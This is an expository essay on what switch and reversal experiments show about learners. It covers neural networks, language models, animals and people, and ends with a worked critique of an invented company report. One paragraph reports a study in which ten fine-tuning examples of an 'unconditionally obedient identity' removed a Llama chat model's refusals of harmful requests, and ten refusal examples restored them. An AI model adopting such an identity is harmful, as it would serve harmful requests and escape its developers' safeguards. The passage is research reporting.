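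The researchers located the damage with Fisher information, which measures how much a network's output changes when its weights change slightly. A normally trained network depended mostly on its middle layers. A network trained on blurred pictures for 100 epochs depended more on its upper layers, and its middle layers stayed underdeveloped after the blur was removed. Upside-down pictures did not change the balance between layers. This fits Lee and colleagues' results, since permuted labels require a correction near the output, while blur removes detail that the layers below need.

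Achille and colleagues compared accuracy only at the end of training, so "no lasting deficit" doesn't mean the networks switched quickly from the permuted labels to the true ones.

It is also unclear whether the damage from blur is permanent. In these experiments the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, shrank by 3% per epoch. After 100 blurred epochs it was about a twentieth of its starting value, so the network had to correct its early learning with much smaller steps. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, replicated the effect of blur, then reset the learning rate to its initial value when switching to clear pictures, and the gap nearly closed.

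Achille and colleagues had argued that the shrinking learning rate could not be the cause, because they saw the same effect with a constant one. But their constant rate was 0.001, which their shrinking schedule reached only after about 128 epochs, so the network trained at that rate took small steps throughout. The learning rate is unlikely to be the only factor, though. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reports that the effect depends on the data and is stronger in deeper networks.

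### Reading the old answer from the middle layers

In a transformer, each layer adds something to a running list of numbers for every token. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into probabilities for the next token. A method called the logit lens applies the same conversion early:

probabilities at layer k = softmax(W · LayerNorm(h_k)).

Here h_k is the list after layer k, LayerNorm rescales it, W holds the model's own output weights, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. These probabilities show roughly what the model would answer if it stopped at layer k.

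In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) applied the logit lens to eleven language models, using prompts that contained examples with either correct or consistently permuted labels. They scored the answers by the labels' usual meanings. Both kinds of prompt gave similar accuracy in the early layers, but the accuracies then diverged. Within each model, this happened at about the same depth on almost every dataset. In the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, the gap reached half its final size around layers 13 and 14.

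The researchers then removed parts of GPT-J after layer 16. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, and feed-forward units process each token separately.

| GPT-J, average of 14 datasets | Correct examples | Permuted examples |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 65.5% | 37.4% |
| No layers after 16 | 64.0% | 47.7% |
| No attention heads after 16 | 64.5% | 47.6% |
| No feed-forward units after 16 | 65.8% | 38.0% |

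Removing the late attention heads brought back some of the old answers and hardly affected performance with correct examples. Much of the effect came from a few heads that attend to earlier examples of the same class and copy their labels. Halawi and colleagues identified five such heads using a toy task about plants, sports and animals. Removing these five narrowed the performance gap between correct and permuted examples by an average of 38.9% on the fourteen real datasets, while removing five random heads barely narrowed it.

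Halawi and colleagues regard these heads as a source of error because they copy false labels. In a switch experiment, the same heads make the model follow the new mapping, which is laid over the old one. The old answer starts to form first, as it does in people who must respond in a hurry, and later components shift the output away from it. A control supports this reading. When the labels were "A" and "B", which have no usual meaning, stopping the computation early gave answers no better than chance.

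However, the separation between early and late layers is only partial. GPT-J's accuracy after layer 16 was already 16 points lower with permuted examples than with correct ones, so more than half of the final 28-point gap arose before the layers that the researchers removed. Removing the late layers also helped two other models much less, by 2.7 points for GPT-2 XL and 0.9 for GPT-NeoX, with standard errors of about 1.5 on each score.

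Another way to look for an old answer is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the answer from the network's activity. Because a probe has thousands of numbers to draw on, it may succeed by finding a pattern that the network never uses. The logit lens is stricter because it reads activity only in the way the model's output layer does, but it can miss information that later layers have yet to convert into that form.

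### Two maps of the week

An experimenter can compare how a network arranges a whole set of concepts before and after a switch. Language models represent the days of the week in a ring, with Monday between Sunday and Tuesday. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) gave an eight-billion-parameter Llama model a prompt that repeatedly paired days that are not normally adjacent, so that the pairs formed a new ring. They then looked at the model's activity along its principal components (the directions in which its representations of the days differ most), starting with the largest.

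The usual ring remained in the first two components and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth, so the new arrangement had been added without replacing the old one. With enough pairs in the prompt, the model predicted the next day by the new order, even though the old arrangement was the larger of the two.

With unrelated words, such as "apple" and "sand", there was no old arrangement to compete. Park and colleagues placed sixteen words on a four-by-four grid and gave the model a long random walk from neighbour to neighbour. They measured the fit between the model's representations and the grid by the Dirichlet energy,

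E = sum of ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² over all pairs of neighbours i and j,

where hᵢ is the average representation of word i. The energy is low when neighbours have similar representations. It reached its minimum shortly before the model became good at predicting valid steps, so Park and colleagues concluded that the model first reorganises its representations and then uses them.

The ICLR blog post *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* offers a simpler explanation. A model can solve the task by recalling which words followed the current word earlier in the prompt. Attention heads called previous-token heads add information about each word's predecessor, and others called induction heads use it to find those words. Removing the 32 strongest induction heads cut accuracy from about 0.90 to about 0.40, and removing the 32 strongest previous-token heads cut it to about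 0.30. Removing 32 random heads lowered it only to 0.85.

The grid stayed visible when the induction heads were removed, so a model can have the right map and still do badly. The map may even be a by-product of previous-token heads, which mix neighbours together because a word's predecessor in a random walk is always its neighbour. In the blog's simulation, sixteen random lists of numbers formed the grid once each had the average of its neighbours added to it. This mixing doesn't explain why the grid takes many words to emerge in the real model, since the previous-token heads are active from the start. But Park and colleagues found in a preliminary test that altering the representations along the main components affected accuracy, which suggests that the map has some role.

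In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could use such a map for anything else. They call a representation "inert" in a given context if it is present but has no causal effect on the response. Four open models continued a random walk well when they had to predict the next word immediately. They did much worse when the walk was in the user's message and the prediction came in their reply, although their representations matched the grid just as closely.

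In a harder task, the models saw the walk and then examples of a rule, such as mapping each word to the word two places below it. On the four-by-four grid, they were right about 40% of the time. When the prompt listed every word's coordinates, some exceeded 75%, so the main obstacle was using the map rather than learning the rule. Finding a new mapping, or traces of an old one, in a network's activity is therefore weak evidence that the network can use it.

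### Training the network back on the old mapping

The remaining test is the third phase of the ABA design. A fast return to mapping A suggests that something from the first phase survived, but it may not be A itself. The network may have kept only general features, as with the image classifier that needed just a new last layer, or the settings may favour fast learning in that phase. Two comparisons help distinguish these explanations.

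| Earlier training | Mapping timed | What a faster return to A would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| B only | A | that a network trained on B would learn A this fast anyway |
| A, then B | C, new but as hard as A | that the network has kept only features useful for any mapping |

Jain and colleagues used a comparison of the first kind in their letter-counting task. Networks that had little practice with the second letter before fine-tuning needed about 3,000 updates to count the first letter perfectly again. A network that had previously learned only the second letter needed 4,500, and succeeded only with a higher learning rate, so the saving was about 0.33. Networks that had often practised the second letter from the start relearned the first in 100 to 1,000 updates.

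The slower return happened in the same networks where Jain and colleagues had found a wrapper, a small change that leaves the original ability intact. Other tests showed the wrapper more clearly. Deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the network's ability to count the first letter and damaged its ability to count the second. A probe could also read the first letter's count from the network's activity, even on strings where that count could not be inferred from the second letter's. The deletion result is stronger evidence than the probe result because deleting neurons changes what the network does.

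Jain and colleagues also trained small models to write stories with plot twists, then to stop, and then to start again. With one method, twists appeared in 12% of stories after the second phase and in 56% after 30 updates of retraining. A model that had never learned to write twists also started at 12% but reached only 31%. All but one of the percentages they report are multiples of a sixteenth, so each probably comes from sixteen stories, which would make the difference nine stories against five. Their loss measurements are more convincing, because the models that had once written twists soon reached a lower loss than the comparison models ever did.

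Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, used held-out questions to show that a model retained knowledge it seemed to have forgotten. They trained the model on invented biographies of 100,000 people, then on questions about them, such as a person's date of birth. Next they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 updates, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. They then retrained copies of the model on half of the old questions. Accuracy on the other half returned to nearly 100%, and to 96% for a model that had completed its training on the new people.

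Retraining on half of the old questions could not have taught the model the answers to the rest, because nobody can infer one invented person's birthday from another's. Those facts must have been in the weights all along. Zheng and colleagues call this kind of loss "spurious forgetting" and attribute it to a change in how the model applies its knowledge to the task. It is less clear whether the model also kept the skill of answering questions, because the retraining was enough practice to teach that skill again.

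Recovery took far less training in their experiment with a Llama chat model. Training on ten examples of a new, unconditionally obedient identity reduced the model's safety score from 100% to 0%, and training on ten examples of refusals brought it back to about 99%. The score counts only responses to harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would also score well. Testing the model on harmless requests would show whether it could still tell them from harmful ones.

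*Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) proposes that the loss is easy to reverse because adapting to a task mainly affects the first few tokens of a model's answer. Zheng and colleagues' 10% figure is the accuracy of the first token alone. One could test this idea by supplying the beginning of the old answer and checking whether the model completes it correctly.

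Zheng and colleagues found that freezing the bottom layers of the network during the new training raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%. None of the other methods they tried exceeded 22%. Lee and colleagues found the last layer most useful for a label flip, but they were looking for the best place to learn a new mapping rather than a way to protect an old one. The tasks also differ too much to support a general rule about which layers store a skill.

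### A network that switches without relearning

Sommers, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Sparks of cognitive flexibility*, built a network that can change its responses without changing its weights. It decides whether a picture fits a hidden rule, such as "the wall is red", and the rule changes every 800 pictures. A pretrained vision network with frozen weights processes each picture. A separate set of 100 numbers, called the context state, directs attention to the wall, the floor or the object by strengthening or weakening the activity of every unit in the vision network.

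After a wrong answer, the program adjusts only the context state, up to 100 times, until the answer to that picture is right. It then makes one small update to the weights that link the context state to the vision network and the vision network to the answer. Ordinary networks that had to change their vision weights needed more pictures to learn each rule. One that made 101 large updates per picture did little better than chance on new pictures.

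Sommers and colleagues also froze all the weights and let only the context state adapt. Late in training, the network reached nearly perfect accuracy on rules it had already been trained on. It also handled new rules and combinations of old ones, though less well. This depended on the earlier slow learning, since adjusting the context state achieved little when they left the connecting weights untrained.

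Such a switch leaves this network's weights unchanged and changes only its activity, as when a language model switches within a prompt. The experiment didn't include a reversal, such as from "the wall is red" to "the wall is not red", so it is unclear whether redirecting attention would be enough to produce one.

The context states explain only part of the network's flexibility. The state for a combination of two rules resembled the states for the individual rules. But the state for a new simple rule about walls was no closer to the states for other wall rules than to the states for unrelated rules, even though the network could often apply the new rule.

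## Judging a claim drawn from a switch experiment

Most claims about what a learner knows rest on its behaviour alone, because few experimenters can look inside it. When a learner adapts badly to a switch, the usual argument runs like this:

1. If the learner had a rule, the change would carry over to every case at once.
2. The change did not carry over to every case at once.
3. So the learner had no rule.

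The conclusion follows if both premises are true. But a learner can have a good rule and still doubt that the mapping has changed, learn too slowly to switch at once, or fail to carry out the new rule.

### Learners that have a rule and still adapt badly

Suppose Rosa, who sorts the cards by colour, takes the first few corrections for mistakes by the experimenter. She keeps putting red cards on the left until the evidence convinces her that the rule has changed, as an ideal observer with unreliable feedback would. She has a rule and doesn't change at once, so the first premise is false. Or she might accept the corrections but think they apply only to boats, so the change wouldn't spread to the other cards.

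A slow learning procedure has a similar effect. The policy-gradient learner described earlier stored its whole skill in one number, yet was far slower to unlearn a mapping than the learner with logarithmic loss. Zentall (2020) describes a proposal by Bitterman to judge an animal's reversal against its own original learning. If a rat took 50 trials to learn which arm of a maze to choose, the experimenter compares that with the number it needs to reverse the choice. This accounts for some tasks being harder for some species, but not for differences in learning procedure, which gave the two simulated learners very different ratios of reversal time to original learning time for the same skill.

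A better first premise would replace "at once" with "together". Let f be accuracy under the new mapping on the items with feedback, and h accuracy on the held-out items. Then

spread = (h_after − h_before) / (f_after − f_before).

A one-number learner halfway through a slow reversal might have gone from 1% to 50% on both sets, which gives a spread of 1. Ivan, after relearning thirty cards one by one, has a spread of 0 on the other ten. Slow learning and doubt about whether the mapping has changed no longer lower a learner's spread, but doubt about the scope of the change still does.

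Failures of execution can also look like partial spread, because they affect some items more than others. When Thimmaiah and colleagues swapped the operators of a programming language, QwQ found the right rules almost as often as before but rarely computed the right final values. In such a case the second premise is doubtful, because the learner may have taken in the change for every case without its answers showing this. An experimenter can check by asking an easier question about the new rule and by testing shorter items or allowing more time.

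### From a fast switch to a rule

Conversely, a learner can switch quickly everywhere without having a rule. For example, a program might classify film reviews by counting words such as "wonderful" and "dull". Putting a minus sign in front of its output would immediately reverse all its answers, even for reviews it has never processed. If it classified 80% of reviews correctly before, it would classify 80% correctly under the reversed labels and fail on the same reviews, such as one that calls a film "anything but dull".

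Counting words is a rule in the sense used here, because one piece of knowledge determines the answer in many cases. But it is not the rule the experimenter hoped to find, and switching the mapping does not distinguish the two. Testing the learner on reviews in which the word count and the reviewer's opinion disagree would distinguish them, with or without a switch.

A learner may also switch fast because it has practiced switching, like Vaughan's pigeons or the cart-pole agents that trained with both normal and reversed controls. Pigeons can also learn to switch by time. When the mapping reverses halfway through every session, experienced birds start making the second choice before the first has stopped being rewarded. The first reversal is therefore the most informative, but a language model's first reversal is hard to identify because its pretraining text may include games in which words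 exchange meanings.

The strength of the evidence from a switch experiment depends on its controls, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 70% of learners with the intended rule carry a reversal over to every held-out item, and that 20% of learners without it do the same through an overlay or practice. A success is then 3.5 times as likely from a learner with the rule (0.7/0.2), and a failure is 2.7 times as likely from one without it (0.8/0.3), so neither result is strong evidence. If easier items raise the 70% to 95%, a failure becomes 16 times as likely from a learner without the rule (0.8/0.05). If new stimuli instead cut the 20% to 2%, a success becomes 35 times as likely from a learner with the rule (0.7/0.02).

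### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists commonly distinguish competence from performance, since a learner can know more than it shows. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) defines competence as a system's underlying knowledge and performance as what the system does when prompted to use it. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on something. They seem to know about falling, and may drop things because they can't control their hands well.

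Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, complain that researchers apply this distinction to language models only to explain away successes. They list three ways a competent model can fail. The test may require an extra skill, as it may have required counting in the dispute over letter-string analogies. The model may have too little computation before it answers. Another mechanism may also interfere, and here they cite work by Nanda and colleagues on networks that learn modular addition, in which sums wrap round like the hours on a clock. Such a network can contain a general method but still get new sums wrong because memorised answers interfere, until further training removes those answers.

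Reversals are designed to produce interference, which makes errors in switch experiments hard to interpret. If every old-rule error counts as only a performance problem, no result could show that a learner lacks a rule. Firestone's solution is to remove the suspected obstacle and test again. For example, chimpanzees might fail to speak only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. He learned some signs and short phrases but not the grammar, and that failure was much better evidence that he lacked the capacity than a failure to speak would have been.

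Firestone describes a similar case in machines. Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same, and all nine stayed at or near chance. On one of these problems, people needed six examples, while the best network could not reliably beat chance after a million. The labels and images gave people no obvious advantage, so Firestone accepts the difference as real for those networks, which are now old. By the same reasoning, if a learner keeps making old-rule errors despite plenty of time, short items and a reminder of the new rule, those errors are fair evidence of a real limitation in the learner.

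Someone who has to depend on the learner may object that its behavior in ideal conditions is irrelevant, because a capability that disappears under load can't be relied on. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, build this objection into their definition of competence, which requires a model to apply the same rule correctly across a whole family of problems, including larger ones and equivalent wordings.

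One test gives a model a shuffled list of comparisons, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and asks about the order of the two people at the ends of the line. A second version rewrites some comparisons in the form "Bob is behind Amy", which leaves the answer the same. With 1,024 people in the line, GPT-4.1 answered 77.5% of the original questions correctly. But when each original question was paired with its rewritten version, the model got both right in only 56.8% of the pairs with two readable answers.

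By this standard hardly anyone is competent at anything, since everyone makes mistakes on a long enough list. Jiang and Zhai's own results show why the older distinction is useful. On lines of up to 1,024 people, GPT-5.4 answered 77.1% of the original questions correctly without reasoning and 99.9% with high reasoning effort. The lower score therefore reflected limited computation, not missing knowledge. With 2,048 people, the model at high effort still scored 94.0% on the original wording but only 65.0% on the rewritten one, though these prompts differed in more than length.

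A researcher asking what a network has learned should remove as many obstacles as possible, whereas an operator should test under the time limits, lengths and distractions of the actual job. A report that a model "can" follow a new rule is of little use to either unless it states the test conditions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against concluding from a single test that a model has or lacks a capacity.

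### Grue, quus and what held-out items exclude

Even perfect performance doesn't show which rule a learner follows. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this with the invented word "grue", which describes things that are green before some time t and blue after it. Every green emerald examined before t fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green". Likewise, if Rosa puts every red card on the right for a thousand cards after the switch, she may be following "red goes right" or "red goes right for the first 1,000 cards, then left".

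Goodman's puzzle concerns what the evidence supports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes a more radical puzzle, which Saul Kripke raised in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein. In it, someone who has never dealt with numbers larger than 57 works out that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person always meant "quus", which gives the same result as addition for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5. All the person's past answers fit both meanings.

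The sceptic's doubt remains even if the person would have given the ordinary sum whenever asked, because people can only add numbers up to some size, and the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from addition only beyond that. Kripke's sceptic grants the person complete knowledge of their own mind and past behaviour, and asks what fact about these makes the rule addition. Kripke also rejects an appeal to a machine built to add, so inspecting a network's weights would not satisfy the sceptic either.

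Some philosophers reply that a better account of dispositions can single out addition, and others that meaning addition is a basic fact that needs no reduction. Kripke develops a solution on Wittgenstein's behalf on which there is no such fact, and explains how people can still properly talk about meaning. An experimenter doesn't have to settle this, because the doubt applies equally to people, pigeons and networks and so gives no reason to credit some of them with a rule and not others.

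Held-out items can exclude rival explanations that the experimenter specifies, such as item-by-item learning or the contrived rule about black circles and white squares, but they cannot exclude every possible rival. With eight objects and two keys, there are 2⁸, or 256, possible mappings. Correct responses to four objects leave 16 of them, and responses to the four held-out objects leave one. A ninth object brings the number back to two, and every further object doubles it.

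They can also limit how often the learner goes wrong on similar items. If the experimenter draws n items at random from a large set and the learner gets all of them right, the 95% upper limit on its error rate for that set is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After a perfect score, the upper limit on the error rate is 53% for four items, 26% for ten and 3% for a hundred. A learner who gets ten cards right could therefore still get a quarter of all such cards wrong. However many cards are tested, the limit applies only to the set they were drawn from.

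### A reversed response without a reversed association

Psychologists sometimes use a reversal to find out where a response came from. Right-handed people, for example, tend to prefer objects on their right, perhaps because of lifelong experience with their right hand. An experimenter can briefly alter that experience in the laboratory. A change in preference would not by itself show that people had learned the original preference this way and have now unlearned it.

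Marc Coutanche and Sharon Thompson-Schill examined three lines of research of this kind in *Reversal Without Remapping*. They argue that behaviour can change without the old association reversing, and that many different changes in associations can produce a reversed response. A participant may have learned something new about the laboratory or another cue in it. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Perils of Trying to Unlearn*, Coutanche says that reversing a lifetime of training in 45 minutes "would be shocking". The change in the laboratory is therefore weak evidence about the preference's origin, though this doesn't show that the preference was innate.

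A useful control is to test people somewhere other than where they learned the reversal. *Reminder Cues Modulate the Renewal Effect in Human Predictive Learning* describes the usual demonstration. A tone comes with a shock in one place until it causes fear, and then comes without the shock in a second place until the fear fades. When the tone plays in the original place again, the fear returns. This demonstration stops the shock rather than reversing a mapping, but the same procedure can show whether a reversed response depends on the room where people learned it. For a fine-tuned language model, the equivalent is a prompt with a different format from the training examples.

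When the goal is to change behaviour, the mechanism may not matter. Coutanche points out that therapy for a fear of spiders has worked if the patient can stay calm near a spider, whether the old association has changed or a new one has covered it. The therapist still has good reason to check that the patient also stays calm at home.

### Robustness is a separate question

Researchers call a learner robust if it keeps performing well under ordinary changes, such as noise, new wording or a different layout. A reversal is an extreme change in that every old answer becomes wrong, but a small one in that a single minus sign can describe it. It also requires the learner to change its answers to the same inputs, whereas ordinary changes require it to keep its answers when the inputs look different.

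There is little reason to expect a single ability behind both adapting to a reversed mapping and coping with noise, so a learner could be good at one and bad at the other. An ideal observer that expects frequent switches reacts to them quickly, but it also abandons a correct mapping more often after a run of unlucky outcomes. In Lee and colleagues' image networks, retraining the last layer worked best after the labels were reversed, while retraining the first block worked best after the photographs were corrupted.

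The ranking of learners can change even between two kinds of switch. In Ye's experiment with failing tools, MiMo did better than DeepSeek when an old group of tools worked again, but worse when a new group began to work.

Jiang and Zhai provide some indirect evidence on ordinary changes. When they replaced "front" and "behind" with "left" and "right" in the same ordering problems, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 93.1% to 70.9%, while the larger Qwen3.5 model's rose from 81.4% to 86.2%. Among the six models, GPT-4.1 dropped from second place to fourth and Qwen rose from third to first. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.71, but with only six models, a value at least that high would occur by chance about once in fifteen times. Results with invented words varied as much. The larger Qwen model did well with made-up comparatives (87.1%), but every model that Jiang and Zhai tested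 with made-up direction words answered inconsistently, even when the prompt explained how the words were related.

If changing two words can change how models rank, a reversal score probably doesn't reliably predict how a model will handle an ordinary change, unless there is evidence for that particular change. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) argues more broadly that benchmark scores in general are a poor measure of competence across tasks, which would include switch scores.

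A direct test would measure many models on a reversal and on several ordinary changes, then correlate the scores. Detecting a true correlation of 0.5 with 80% probability takes about 29 models. The experimenter would also have to allow for general ability, because stronger models tend to do better at everything. If x is the switch score, y the robustness score and z general ability, the correlation that remains is

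r_xy.z = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)).

Suppose the two scores correlate at 0.6 with each other and each correlates at 0.75 with general ability. After controlling for general ability, the correlation between them is 0.0375/0.4375, or about 0.09, so the switch score would add almost nothing to an ordinary ability test.

### One invented report, line by line

Suppose a company fine-tunes a language model to send customers' messages about bills to desk 1 and those about faults to desk 2. The model sorts 96% of messages correctly. The company then swaps the desks, retrains the model on 200 messages and holds out another 200. Its report concludes that the model "understands what customers need and will cope with changes to our products".

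| Pattern | In the report | Claim it supports | Missing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy collapses at the switch | 96% before, 4% before any retraining | None, because a model with the same weights and no news of the exchange gives the same answers | A prompt that announces the exchange |
| Held-out items change along with the others | 4% to 92% on held-out messages, 4% to 95% on the rest (spread 0.97) | The answers share something that retraining can reverse as a whole | Messages whose wording suggests the wrong desk, such as a fault on the billing page |
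| Slower than a fresh learner | 60 updates, against 50 for a copy that never learned the first mapping | Earlier training slowed this model slightly under this procedure | Several copies of each, and other learning rates |
| States the new rule but fails on some items | Names the right desk for faults, but sorts only 11 of 20 long messages correctly | The model knows the new rule and applies it unreliably to long messages | The same long messages before the switch |
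| Returns quickly to the first mapping | 8 updates | Something useful for the first mapping was present | A copy trained only on the exchanged desks, then on the original ones |
| No ordinary change tested | None | None about new products | Messages about new products, with spelling mistakes or in another style |

The company has no evidence for the second half of its conclusion, and a model that only looks for words like "invoice" could have produced the evidence for the first half. The company could defend the narrower claim that, after 60 updates, the model sent 92% of unseen messages of the same kind to the exchanged desks but was unreliable on long ones.
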